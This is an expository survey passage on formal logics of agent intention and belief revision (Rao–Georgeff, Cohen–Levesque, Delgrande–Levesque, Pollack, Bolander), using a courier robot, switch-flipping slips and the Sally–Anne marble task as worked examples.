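All these release conditions depend on what the agent believes. The open-minded rule mentions goals, but the courier gives up its goal because it believes the dispatcher has cancelled, and the cancellation message could be forged. The courier can therefore follow its rule correctly and still stop at the wrong time. In the earlier example, it opened its empty gripper in room B and recorded a delivery. Its belief store now contains "parcel in B", so all three strategies let it drop the intention while the parcel is still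 in room A. Once it has dropped the intention, it has no commitment that would make it go back and look.

A false belief can also make an agent keep an intention for too long. If the colleague delivers the parcel but the robot never receives the report, it may search the corridors for a parcel that is already in room B. Leask gives the example of a Mars rover whose wheels slip as it backs up to a collection bin, so that a rock falls in by accident. The rover should then drop its intention to deposit the rock, but it can do so only if it notices that the rock is already in the bin.

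Replacing B*p* with *p* in the rule doesn't avoid the problem. The robot would then have to keep its intention until the parcel was actually in room B, but it can apply that rule only by checking its sensors and forming a belief. A designer can require better evidence before the robot forms that belief, such as a camera image of the parcel in room B as well as a signal that the gripper has opened.

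### Doing an action and succeeding at it

Rao and Georgeff's logic has separate formulas for performing an action and for succeeding at it. For an action *e*,

done(*e*) ≡ succeeded(*e*) ∨ failed(*e*).

If the courier closes its gripper on nothing, done(pickup) and failed(pickup) are both true, but if it never tries, neither is. Rao and Georgeff illustrate the difference with a bank thief, for whom a successful robbery, a failed one and no attempt at all have different consequences. A failed attempt still changes the world. The missed grasp might push the parcel out of reach, for example, and the courier would then need a different plan.

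Under the axiom linking intention to action, I(does(*e*)) → does(*e*), an agent that intends to perform action *e* now will perform it. Performing the action is separate from succeeding at it, because the agent chooses what to attempt but its surroundings determine whether the attempt succeeds. A courier that intends to perform a pickup now will perform it, but may not end up holding anything.

A further axiom concerns what the agent notices:

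done(*e*) → B(done(*e*)).

After the missed grasp, the courier believes that it has performed a pickup. From the definition of "done", it can infer only that the pickup either succeeded or failed. Rao and Georgeff assume that agents notice which actions they have performed, but not necessarily whether those actions succeeded. This is reasonable for a robot whose motor signals only that it has finished moving. If they had also assumed that agents notice success and failure, the courier would always know when it had missed, and their logic could not describe its false belief that it was holding the parcel.

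Cohen and Levesque make the related assumption that their agent is always right about which basic actions it has done. They also assume the agent expects that if an action brings about some result, it will realise that the result holds. Creel notes that we can infer nothing from this about what the agent will believe if the action does not happen as expected.

### Two theorems about success

Rao and Georgeff's Theorem 1 is about what a committed agent will come to believe. If a blindly committed agent intends *p*, it will eventually believe *p*:

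I(inev ◇*p*) → inev ◇B*p*.

Under the blind strategy, the agent either comes to believe *p* or intends *p* forever. Another axiom, meant to prevent endless procrastination, requires the agent to give up every intention at some time, so it must come to believe *p*. The theorem extends to a single-minded agent if it continues to believe that success is possible until it believes it has succeeded, and to an open-minded agent if it keeps its goal until then.

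The conclusion concerns only what the agent believes, as the crushed parcel shows. A blind courier must keep its intention until it believes the parcel is in B, but it may not keep the intention forever. So if it satisfies all the axioms, it must eventually believe that it has delivered a parcel that never arrived.

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that whatever the agent believes is true, which is axiom T from the logic of knowledge. Under the same conditions as before, the agent now actually succeeds:

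I(inev ◇*p*) → inev ◇*p*.

Rao and Georgeff call such an agent *competent*, but admit that the condition is often hard for real agents to meet, since it requires true beliefs about whether their intentions will be realised. They suggest limiting the condition to the agent's beliefs about the present, or about basic actions. The courier would then have to be right about whether the parcel is in B now, but not about whether it will get there. This weaker condition is enough for the proof, which applies axiom T only to the belief B*p* that Theorem 1 supplies. A designer who can't make all of a robot's beliefs reliable should therefore prioritise the belief that allows it to stop.

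Both theorems have a stranger weakness, which is that they can guarantee a goal will be achieved even if nobody acts on it. Creel quotes an example that Singh used against a similar, earlier result by Cohen and Levesque. Suppose Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German politician, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that this will never happen, and he is always right about whether Kohl is there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man does anything to bring it about.

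The proof works much like Rao and Georgeff's. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal forever, so Singh must drop his at some point. He may do so only once he believes that Kohl is on the summit, and that belief must be true. It therefore follows from an assumption about when people give up their goals that Kohl will be on the summit. Singh blamed the way Cohen and Levesque had expressed the assumption that goals are eventually dropped, and also the lack of a "fairness" assumption, under which an agent that repeatedly attempts an action eventually succeeds.

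Rao and Georgeff recognised a similar fault in their own theorems. Their proofs never use the axiom linking intention to action, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Some of the theorems' conditions are also outside the agent's control. They therefore proved a third theorem, which says that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded, and will succeed if it is competent, provided it performs only actions it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs as it acts. They think it reasonable to expect an agent to keep those beliefs "in a world free of surprises". A courier's world is not free of surprises if a passer-by might shut its door.

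### Intending a filling without intending the pain

A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will inevitably hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. If the anaesthetic works unexpectedly well, she won't look for another way to hurt herself, as she would if she were committed to being in pain. A theory of intention should allow her to intend the filling without intending the pain.

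The case is difficult for Cohen and Levesque because they require every goal world to be one of the agent's belief worlds. The patient believes that a filling always hurts, so she is in pain in every belief world where she gets one. She gets a filling in all her goal worlds, so she is in pain in all of them too, which makes pain one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque reply that a dental patient's goal of being in pain need not be a *persistent* goal. If she hears of a painless technique, she can drop the goal without first believing that she has been in pain or never will be. This violates the BEFORE clause in the definition of a persistent goal, so she was never committed to the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that the reply works only if she might stop believing that the filling will hurt, so it fails for a patient who will always believe this. Creel also concludes that the persistent goal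 solves the problem in many cases but not perfectly, and adds that Cohen and Levesque admit this.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, every belief world must contain a goal world, but an agent may also have goal worlds that match none of its belief worlds. A patient who believes that her filling will hurt can therefore have a goal world in which it doesn't. Since a goal must hold in every goal world, pain is not one of her goals, and the same method keeps it out of her intentions. She can still use her belief about the pain when she decides to bring a painkiller.

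The solution has two drawbacks. The patient's goal worlds can include futures that she believes are impossible. The solution also handles only consequences that she believes will follow, not those that follow by logic alone. An agent in this system still intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it intends, just as it believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes.

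Rao and Georgeff describe another drawback in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991). Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will. They conclude that Cohen and Levesque's theory captures some aspects of this thesis faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Their own logic solves all of these problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

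### Little Nell and the self-cancelling rescue

*A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) describes a case in which an agent drops an intention because it expects to succeed. Little Nell is tied to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley, a problem-solving program, has the rule "If Nell is going to be mashed, I must remove her from the tracks". It makes a plan to reach her in time and adds to its world model that it will carry out the plan. The model now implies that Nell will be safe, so the part of the program that keeps the model consistent deletes "Nell is going to be mashed". It then deletes the rescue plan, which no longer has a justification. Without the plan, Nell is in danger again. Dudley might repeat this cycle forever, or might conclude that she is safe even if it does nothing.

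Dudley's mistake resembles sensible behaviour. In one of Thomason's examples, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, then learns that a friend will bring some. He can reasonably drop his intention, because he now believes he will have beer anyway. Dudley also believes his goal will come about, but his belief depends on the intention he is about to drop.

Cohen and Levesque avoid the disaster because their agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has succeeded or never will, so it doesn't drop the goal just because it believes that Nell *will* be safe. Rao and Georgeff's agent likewise stops only when it believes that *p* is true now, or when it loses the goal or the belief that success is possible. They add that their agent can work out that it may fail if it does something other than what it intends.

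Thomason objects that Cohen and Levesque's agents can be too stubborn. Alex would have to keep his intention to buy beer even after his friend promised to bring some. Thomason concedes that this may not matter much for robots that receive their main goals as commands. Cohen and Levesque's relative intentions could also let Alex drop his intention, if he had made it depend on the belief that nobody else would bring beer.

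Thomason also rejects the computer scientist Andrew Haas's proposal that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* be mashed. Dudley still has this reason when he expects to save her. But Alex's friend might forget the beer, so Alex would have to keep his intention too. And since a stock might rise or fall, an investor would have a reason both to buy it and to sell it.

McDermott thought the program needed to express "Nell is going to be mashed *unless I save her*", but did not know how to make it do so. Thomason turns this idea into a rule that you should drop an intention if you believe its goal would come about even if you acted on no plan to achieve it. Alex can drop his intention because he would have beer without acting on any such plan, but Dudley must keep his because Nell would die.

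The rule's wording has to cover all the agent's plans for the goal. Suppose Dudley can reach Nell by two equally good routes and chooses one. If he did not take that route, he would take the other, and Nell would still be safe. Under a rule that considered only the chosen plan, he would therefore drop it. The phrase "if Dudley did nothing" would also be unclear, since he might spend the time cooking breakfast.

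Thomason suggests two ways for a program to apply the rule. The first is to predict what would happen if it followed the plan it already has. Dudley, for example, may already plan to spend the morning making and eating breakfast, washing the dishes and reading a novel, and he can predict what would happen to Nell if he did. The second is to store the reasons for its beliefs about the future and check whether its belief that the goal will be achieved depends on its own intended actions. If the courier believes "the parcel will be in B by ten" because it intends to carry the parcel there, it must keep that intention. If it believes this because a colleague is carrying the parcel, it can drop the intention. As before, the rule depends on belief, so a courier that is wrong about the colleague will abandon a delivery nobody else is making.

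Even sincere promises may not settle who will act. Thomason imagines that Dudley has a colleague, Dick Daring, and that each promises to rescue Nell from an oncoming train if the other does not. If each relies on the other's promise, both stay at home and the train hits her. If each allows for the other reasoning this way, both go. If they take the same reasoning one step further, both stay at home again, and unless they can talk to each other, neither has a reason to stop at any particular step.

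## How can an agent represent having done something it did not mean to do?

Rao and Georgeff, like Cohen and Levesque, assume that an agent is always right about which basic actions it has performed. *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (Delgrande and Levesque, 2012) gives an example where this assumption fails. An agent faces three switches, all off. It means to flip the centre switch, but the light is bad and it flips the left one. It now has false beliefs about two switches and about its own action. To describe this case, a theory has to represent both what the agent did and what it meant to do.

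### Situations as histories

Delgrande and Levesque use the situation calculus, a logical language that McCarthy and Hayes set out in 1969. A *situation* is a starting state together with all the actions done since. S₀ is the actual starting situation, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. After the courier robot picks up the parcel and moves, the situation is do(move, do(pickup, S₀)). Two runs that leave the robot and the parcel in the same places still end in different situations if the robot's actions were different.

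For each fact that can change, the designer writes a formula for when it holds after an action. For example,

Held(do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *a* = pickup ∨ (Held(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ putdown).

The courier holds the parcel after an action exactly when that action was a pickup, or when the courier already held the parcel and the action was not a putdown. Raymond Reiter devised this form of rule so that the designer doesn't have to list everything each action leaves unchanged.

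The agent may not know which situation it is in. B(*s*′, *s*) means that in situation *s* the agent considers *s*′ possible, so B does the work of the arrows between worlds. Scherl and Levesque gave a rule for how B changes when the agent acts:

B(*s*′, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ ∃*t* [B(*t*, *s*) ∧ *s*′ = do(*a*, *t*) ∧ (SF(*a*, *t*) ≡ SF(*a*, *s*))]

SF(*a*, *s*) holds when the sensor attached to action *a* would return "yes" in situation *s*. The rule adds *a* to the history of each situation *t* that the agent considered possible, and keeps the result only if the sensor would have given the same reading in *t* as it gave in reality. Actions without a sensor always count as returning "yes", so they eliminate no situations.

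When the courier looks at a shut door, the rule removes every situation in which the door is open. If the courier had considered both an open door and a shut door possible, it now believes the door is shut. But if it had considered only an open door possible, no situations remain, and it believes everything, including that the door is both open and shut.

In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) define this same operation as the intersection of the states the agent considers possible with the states that fit the observation. They require a belief state to contain at least one state, so their definition does not cover an observation that rules out every state the agent considers possible. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) also avoids the problem. It uses a theory in which sensing only adds knowledge, and sets aside the case where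 an observation contradicts a belief.

Scherl and Levesque's rule has another limitation, which matters more for the switches. The rule adds the same action *a* to the real history and to every history the agent considers possible, so an agent that flips the left switch always believes that it flipped the left switch.

### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians distinguish belief *revision*, in which the agent learns something about a world that has stayed the same, from belief *update*, in which the agent learns that the world has changed. Suppose the courier believes that exactly one of two doors is open, but not which. If its camera shows that door 1 is open, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that door 2 is shut. If instead it learns that someone has just opened door 1, it should update its beliefs and conclude nothing about door 2, which may already have been open. Katsuno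 and Mendelzon's postulates for update give this answer by changing each possible world separately and then pooling the results.

The standard postulates for belief revision are called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Let *K* be the set of everything the agent believes, *K* ∗ *p* the set after revision by *p*, and *K* + *p* the result of simply adding *p* and drawing the consequences. Delgrande and Levesque list eight postulates. The following matter most for an agent that has made a mistake.

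| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The agent accepts the new information |
| Minimal change where nothing conflicts | if ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* fits the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds *p* |
| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is inconsistent only if *p* contradicts itself | Learning something surprising does not make the agent believe everything |

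The courier at the shut door violates the third postulate under Scherl and Levesque's rule. The postulates do not determine which old beliefs it should give up instead. It needs a *plausibility ranking* to decide that, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988. The ranking gives each possibility a whole number from 0 upwards. The agent believes what holds in all the possibilities ranked 0. When it learns *p*, it bases its beliefs on the lowest-ranked possibilities in which *p* holds.

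*Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2000) adds such a ranking to Scherl and Levesque's rule. In its example, an agent in room 2 believes that the light in room 1 is off, and considers a situation with the light on possible but less plausible. When it walks to room 1 and senses that the light is on, it rules out the more plausible situation and accepts the other. It can also distinguish its two changes of mind, believing that it was right to think it was in room 2, because it has moved since, but wrong about the light.

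In this theory the ranks never change, and a situation that disagrees with a sensor is permanently eliminated. Ma, Liu and Miller (2012) show in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* that one wrong reading can therefore lead an agent to eliminate every situation. Their agent is in room 1 with the light off. It gives rank 0 to being in room 2 with the light on, and rank 1 to the true situation. Its light sensor wrongly reads "on", which eliminates the true situation. A second sensor then correctly reports that the agent is in room 1, which eliminates the only situation left. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues keep every situation and change its rank instead.

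### The wrong switch, step by step

Delgrande and Levesque also change ranks instead of discarding situations, and they allow the agent to be wrong about what it did. The designer supplies a relation Alt(*i*, *a*, *s*), which holds when an agent that means to do *i* in situation *s* might do *a* instead. For a row of buttons, Alt might relate pressing each button to pressing that button or one next to it. They also extend B to four arguments. B(*s*′, *n*, σ, *s*) means that *s*′ has rank *n* for an agent that is actually in *s* and thought it was doing the actions in the list σ.

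The ranks change according to the kind of action. Let *h* be one more than the highest rank in use.

- After a physical action, a history in which the agent did what it meant to do keeps its rank. A history in which it did one of the alternatives has *h* added to its rank.
- After the agent senses or hears that *p* is true, all the histories in which *p* holds move down together until the lowest is at 0. All the others have *h* added.

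Suppose the agent at the switches knows that all three are off, and that Alt allows it to miss by one place. It means to flip the centre switch but flips the left one. Only rank 0 is in use at the start, so *h* is 1. The agent then senses whether the left switch is on. By now the highest rank in use is 1, so *h* is 2.

| What the agent may have done | Left switch | Centre switch | Rank after the flip | Rank after sensing that the left is on |
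|---|---|---|---|---|
| flipped the centre | off | on | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| flipped the left | on | off | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| flipped the right | off | off | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

After the flip, the agent believes that the centre switch is on and the left one is off. After sensing, it believes that the left switch is on, that the centre one is off, and that it flipped the left one. It corrects its belief about the centre switch without looking at it, because the three beliefs belong to the same history.

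One definition in the paper needs a small correction to give these numbers. As written, it takes the lowest rank across every list σ, including the list of an agent that meant to flip the left switch, for which "left on" is at rank 0. The agent in the example would then have nothing at rank 0. Delgrande and Levesque's worked example takes the lowest rank within one list, and they added this to the definition a year later.

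In that worked example, an agent tries to paint an object red. The object may or may not already be red, and the attempt does nothing. The agent believes the object is now red until it looks and sees that it is not. It then concludes that the painting failed and that the object was not red to begin with, since a red object would have stayed red.

The list σ never changes, so in the switch example it still contains "flip centre" after the agent has realised that it flipped the left. The theory therefore represents the slip as a mismatch between σ and the history at rank 0. However, the agent's beliefs are about the histories, and σ is only a label attached to them. To report "I meant the centre switch but flipped the left", a program would have to compare σ with the history at rank 0.

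The same approach handles the courier's missed grasp if Alt lists "nothing happens" as an alternative to pickup. After the miss, the courier believes it is holding the parcel (rank 0) and considers an empty hand less plausible (rank 1). When its touch sensor reports no contact, the empty hand moves to rank 0. The courier then believes that the preconditions of pickup hold and can try again.

### Slips that nobody listed

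The designer must write Alt in advance, and the agent can recover only from the slips that Alt covers. Suppose the agent means to flip the left switch but flips the right one, two places away. Alt does not relate these actions, so the rule supplies no situations for an agent with "flip left" on its list. The agent therefore believes everything, as the courier did under Scherl and Levesque's rule.

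Alt can also depend on the circumstances. Delgrande and Levesque describe an agent that always pushes the button it intends when the light is on, but may push the one next to it when the light is off. If such an agent is wrongly certain that the light is on, it can flip the wrong switch without considering that it might have. When it then senses that the left switch is on, none of the histories it considers possible fits what it sensed.

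The problem arises because the rule uses Alt to determine both which slips can happen and which slips the agent thinks may have happened. Delgrande and Levesque (2013), in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, suggest using a separate relation for each. A designer could then describe a poor darts player who believes that he always hits the board.

The 2013 theory also gives each alternative its own rank, so that missing by two places can be less plausible than missing by one. Two outcomes can share rank 0, so an agent that flips a coin believes that the coin landed heads or tails without believing either one in particular. It keeps "the flip failed" as a less plausible possibility at rank 1. Delgrande and Levesque treat the world as deterministic, so the agent performs either a "flip heads" or a "flip tails" action and doesn't know which until it looks.

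Because the ranks of successive slips now add up, the agent can be unsure which of its actions went wrong. Suppose a light is on, the agent toggles its switch twice, and the light is then off. A failure of either toggle has rank 1.

| Toggles that worked | Light | 2012 rank before looking | 2013 rank before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | on | 0 | 0 |
| only the second | off | 1 | 1 |
| only the first | off | 2 | 1 |
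| neither | on | 3 | 2 |

Under the 2013 rule, the agent concludes that one of the toggles failed but cannot tell which. Under the 2012 rule, it would conclude that the first one failed, only because that rule ranks each new slip higher than anything before it. Nothing in the example supports blaming the first toggle over the others, so the 2013 result is better.

The agent can use the same arithmetic to compare a slip with a false starting belief. If it gives rank 1 to the light having been off at the start, it has a third explanation, in which both toggles worked, and all three explanations are equally plausible. If it gives that starting state rank 2 or more, it still believes that a toggle failed.

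### The latest report always wins

In the 2012 theory, sensing is always correct, but the agent can also be told something false, and it believes the most recent information it received. Suppose it senses that the left switch is on, and a passer-by then tells it that the left switch is off. The histories in which the left switch is off move from ranks 2 and 3 to 0 and 1, and the true history moves from 0 to 4. The agent again believes that it flipped the centre switch, as it had meant to. If it senses the left switch once more, it changes its mind back.

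Delgrande and Levesque acknowledge that preferring the most recent information is contentious, and they chose it partly for simplicity. They suggest replacing each rank with a pair of numbers, where the second number only breaks ties in the first. Sensing would change the first number and hearsay the second, so hearsay could not override sensing, but a wrong sensor reading would still override everything else.

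An earlier theory allowed an agent to reject a report. In *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2006) rank both actions and observations, and add up the ranks along each complete history. The agent believes the history with the lowest total. In their example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. Alice is at the desk at time 1 and Eve at time 2, and Trent then reports that someone has taken a bite. Bob gives rank 1 to Alice taking the bite, because she has shared cookies with him before, rank 2 to Eve taking it, and rank 9 to the cookie being whole despite Trent's report. The history in which Alice took the bite has the lowest total, so Bob believes that she did.

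If the ranks for the two bites had been 5 and 6, and the rank for a false report only 3, Bob would have concluded that Trent was wrong. A second independent report of the same strength would have raised the combined rank for both reports being false to 6, and Bob would have blamed Alice instead. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) describes this as one advantage of adding ranks, since weak evidence may have to recur before it changes the agent's beliefs.

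The conclusions depend on the numbers, which someone has to choose. Hunter and Delgrande propose deriving them from probabilities by subtracting each probability, suitably scaled, from a constant. They state that the history with the lowest total is then the most probable one. This is true in the cookie example but not in general, because the probability of a history is a product and the total is a sum. A history whose two steps have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 can get a lower total than one with 0.3 and 0.35, although it is less probable (0.06 versus 0.105).

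### Sensors that give wrong readings

In *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions*, Claßen and Delgrande (2021) treat faulty sensors and unpredictable actions the same way. Every action has some arguments that the agent sets and others that "nature" sets. In push(*x*, *y*), the agent chooses the switch *x* it means to push, and nature chooses the switch *y* it actually pushes, with rank |*x* − *y*|. When the agent reads a light sensor, nature chooses whether the sensor works, wrongly reads "on" or wrongly reads "off". A working sensor has rank 0, and each kind of error has rank 1.

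Suppose an agent has no idea whether a light is on, and its sensor reads "off", "on" and "on". The table gives the lowest rank for each state of the light.

| Readings so far | Light on | Light off | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 0 | The light is off |
| off, on | 1 | 1 | Nothing either way |
| off, on, on | 1 | 2 | The light is on, and the first reading was wrong |

The agent no longer automatically believes the latest reading, so the switch example also changes. Suppose the agent means to push the centre switch, and a sensor of this kind then indicates that the left switch is on. Either the agent pushed the left switch and the sensor worked, or it pushed the centre switch and the sensor was wrong. Both explanations have rank 1, so the agent can't tell whether it slipped. If the sensor reads "on" again, the slip stays at rank 1 and the explanation that the sensor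 was wrong rises to rank 2, so the agent concludes that it pushed the wrong switch.

Like the earlier calculation with probabilities, this way of counting assumes that errors are independent, so a stuck sensor can make the agent increasingly confident of something false. Claßen and Delgrande leave such lasting malfunctions to future work.

The agent can calculate these beliefs using only the arguments it chose and the readings it received. Claßen and Delgrande call them *intensional* beliefs, in contrast to *extensional* beliefs, which an all-knowing observer would work out from the actions that took place. A robot can compute only intensional beliefs because it has no access to nature's choices.

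Claßen and Delgrande also found a fault in earlier theories of belief in the situation calculus. For example, a robot arm might have an electromagnet that can lift an iron object only if the current is on. The robot doesn't know whether the current is on, and attempts a pickup without observing the result. The usual rule removes every situation in which the pickup was impossible, so the robot comes to believe that the current is on and that it has lifted the object. Delgrande and Levesque had avoided this by assuming that every action is always possible. Claßen and Delgrande instead let an impossible action have no effect, so the robot still doesn't know whether the current is on or whether it has lifted the object.

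### Working out what the agent believes after a run

All these theories prescribe how an agent should change its beliefs. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) cite the 2012 theory as one such prescription in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, and measure what language-model agents actually do.

A program that follows such a theory has to compute the agent's beliefs after a series of actions. Claßen and Delgrande (2022), in *Projection of Belief in the Presence of Nondeterministic Actions and Fallible Sensing*, give two methods for doing this and a prototype written in Prolog. One method translates a question about the agent's later beliefs into a question about the starting situations. The other updates the stored situations and ranks after each action.

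In one example, an agent dips what it believes is litmus paper into a liquid that may be an acid or a base. The agent ranks possibilities, with higher ranks being less plausible, and gives rank 1 to the possibility that the paper is plain. After the dip, a sensor reports that the paper is still white. A false "white" reading has rank 2, so the agent concludes that the paper was never litmus, and doesn't know whether the liquid is an acid. If plain paper had had rank 3, the agent would have concluded that the sensor was wrong. It cannot conclude that it failed to dip the paper, because the designer gave that action no alternatives.

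Keeping the alternatives in reserve takes a lot of memory. If each attempt to flip the centre switch could move any of three switches, ten attempts produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. A designer could save memory by deleting the least plausible ones. But if the true history was among those deleted, a later observation may again leave the agent with no situation that fits.

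## How can one agent represent that another is mistaken?

A second robot can consistently believe that the door is shut and that the courier robot now believes it is open, but the courier itself can't consistently believe both. If *p* is "the door is open", the second robot's beliefs are B₂¬*p* and B₂B₁*p*, where B₁ stands for the courier's beliefs and B₂ for the second robot's. To hold both beliefs, the second robot has to store the courier's beliefs separately from its own. Early programs that reasoned about other people's plans did not do this.

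### Keeping Tom out of a mail file

Some question-answering programs tried to work out the plan behind a question to give a more useful answer. James Allen's program, one of the first, used the rule that someone who wants a condition to hold may want to perform an action that has this condition as a precondition. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, pointed out that the rule doesn't specify who believes that the condition is a precondition. Allen's program treated a single set of action descriptions as the beliefs of both the person asking and the program, so it could not represent a person who was wrong about what an action does.

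Pollack treated a plan as a state of mind. Suppose a man plans to find out how Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital, but she has already gone home. The call won't achieve his goal, yet he does have the plan, because he believes the call will work. In Pollack's definition, an agent has a plan to achieve something by a set of acts if it

- believes that it can carry out each act,
- believes that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each plays a part, and
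- intends each act, and intends it as a way of achieving the goal.

Any of these beliefs may be false, in which case the plan is invalid and the agent can't fulfil at least one of its intentions. Pollack returned to this view of plans in the 1990 chapter "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes".

Pollack's main example is a user of a computer mail system who wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file. He asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. The woman answering him believes that Tom is the system manager, and that file permissions don't apply to system managers. She thinks the user believes that setting the permissions will keep Tom out, but she doesn't believe this herself. Pollack calls such a plan *ill-formed*. The woman can tell him the command and warn him that it won't stop Tom. If she had believed that nobody could set the permissions that way, she would have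 judged the act *unexecutable*, and might have suggested moving the file to a password-protected directory instead.

A good answer also depends on why the user is wrong. Under the answerer's own rule, restricting a file to a group keeps out everyone except the group's members and the system manager. She can explain his mistake in two ways.

| What the user may believe about permissions | What he may believe about Tom | What he needs to hear |
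|---|---|---|
| They keep out everyone outside the group | Tom is not on the faculty | Permissions don't apply to the system manager |
| They keep out everyone outside the group except the system manager | Tom is neither on the faculty nor the system manager | Tom is the system manager |

For the explanation in the top row, she drops one condition from her own rule. For the other explanation, she ascribes her own rule to the user along with a false belief about Tom. Pollack implemented both methods in SPIRIT, a small demonstration program that answered a few questions about computer mail.

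Sometimes the observer cannot see why an agent thinks a plan would work, as when a man says he wants to talk to Kathy and so needs to learn to stand on his head. Pollack calls this *incoherent* rather than ill-formed. The mail question would also be incoherent if the answerer thought the user knew that Tom was on the faculty.

An ascribed belief is a guess that later evidence can overturn. Konolige and Pollack, in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, therefore treat ascription as weighing arguments for rival candidates. The observer can also be mistaken. Pollack assumed that the answerer always takes its own beliefs to be complete and correct, which she considered reasonable for a question-answering system. If Tom gave up the system manager's job last week, a system that still believed he held it would "correct" a user who was right.

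An observer may also need to correct an agent that wrongly doubts a plan. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* defines an explanation here as the smallest replacement of a false belief with a true one that would let the agent know the plan works. In its example, an agent wrongly believes that an object is not made of metal, so it doesn't know that a plan will break the object.

### Sally and the moved marble

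Pollack's user already held his false belief at the start. To work out how someone acquires a false belief, an observer has to keep track of which events that person has missed. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story that goes back to Wimmer and Perner (1983). Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. Children under four generally give the marble's real location, the box.

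Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* formalises the story in dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to possible-worlds models. An event has preconditions and effects, like a step in a plan, and arrows that show what each agent takes to be happening when the event occurs.

Before Anne moves the marble, the model needs only one world, *w*, in which the marble is in the basket. Both agents consider only *w* possible. The model of Anne's action contains two events, neither with a precondition.

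| Event | Effect | What Anne thinks is happening | What Sally thinks is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| *move* (the actual event) | marble in the box, no longer in the basket | *move* | *nothing* |
| *nothing* | none | *nothing* | *nothing* |

An operation called the product update computes the new model in three steps.

1. Pair each world with every event whose preconditions hold there. This gives (*w*, *move*) and (*w*, *nothing*).
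2. Apply each event's effects. The marble is in the box in (*w*, *move*) and in the basket in (*w*, *nothing*).
3. Draw an agent's arrow from one pair to another if the agent has an arrow between the two worlds and also between the two events.

| World after the move | Marble | Worlds Anne considers possible there | Worlds Sally considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*w*, *move*) (the actual world) | box | (*w*, *move*) only | (*w*, *nothing*) only |
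| (*w*, *nothing*) | basket | (*w*, *nothing*) only | (*w*, *nothing*) only |

In the actual world, Sally considers only (*w*, *nothing*) possible, so she believes that the marble is in the basket. Anne considers only the actual world possible, so she believes that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket. Sally also believes that Anne thinks it is in the basket. Sally learns nothing about the marble when she returns, so if she wants it and acts on her beliefs, she will look in the basket.

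Bolander found a flaw in this first version. The description of the event includes Sally thinking that nothing is happening, so the calculation gives her the false belief even if she stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble. He corrected this by making the arrows depend on who can see whom. Sally's arrow from *move* now leads back to *move* if she can see Anne and to *nothing* if she can't, and leaving the room changes what she can see. The corrected model also needs only two events for any number of agents, whereas a model with fixed arrows would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for *n* agents, or 1,025 for eleven.

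The calculation fails if Anne then tells Sally where the marble is. A standard announcement would remove the only world Sally considers possible, leaving her with none, like the courier at the shut door under Scherl and Levesque's rule. Bolander's stories contain no announcements, so the problem doesn't arise in them.

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that reasons in this way. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.

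### The cost of planning around other people's beliefs

An agent can also use these events as the steps of a plan. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) defines a planning problem by a starting model, a finite set of actions and a goal that may mention what agents know. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent collecting a parcel that contains a birthday present. She wants to have the parcel, her husband to know that she has it, and her daughter not to know.

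The 2011 theory covers knowledge but not false belief, so in its version of the marble story Sally is merely unsure whether Anne has moved the marble.

Nested beliefs can make planning much harder. Without beliefs, a finite set of facts allows only finitely many states, so a search must end. Beliefs about beliefs remove this limit. Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with two generals who can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General *a* sends word that he will attack at dawn. When the message arrives, *b* knows the plan, but *a* doesn't know that *b* knows. If *b* sends a confirmation and it arrives, *a* knows that *b* knows, but *b* doesn't know that it arrived. The model starts with two worlds, and each delivered message adds another.

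Bolander and Andersen proved that no algorithm can determine, for every problem with several agents, whether a plan exists. They showed how to encode any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. The worlds represent the non-blank cells of the machine's tape, and each action carries out one step of its program. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every machine. A planner can still try all plans in order of length. It will find a plan if one exists, but may otherwise search forever.

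Later work asked whether simpler actions would make the problem solvable.

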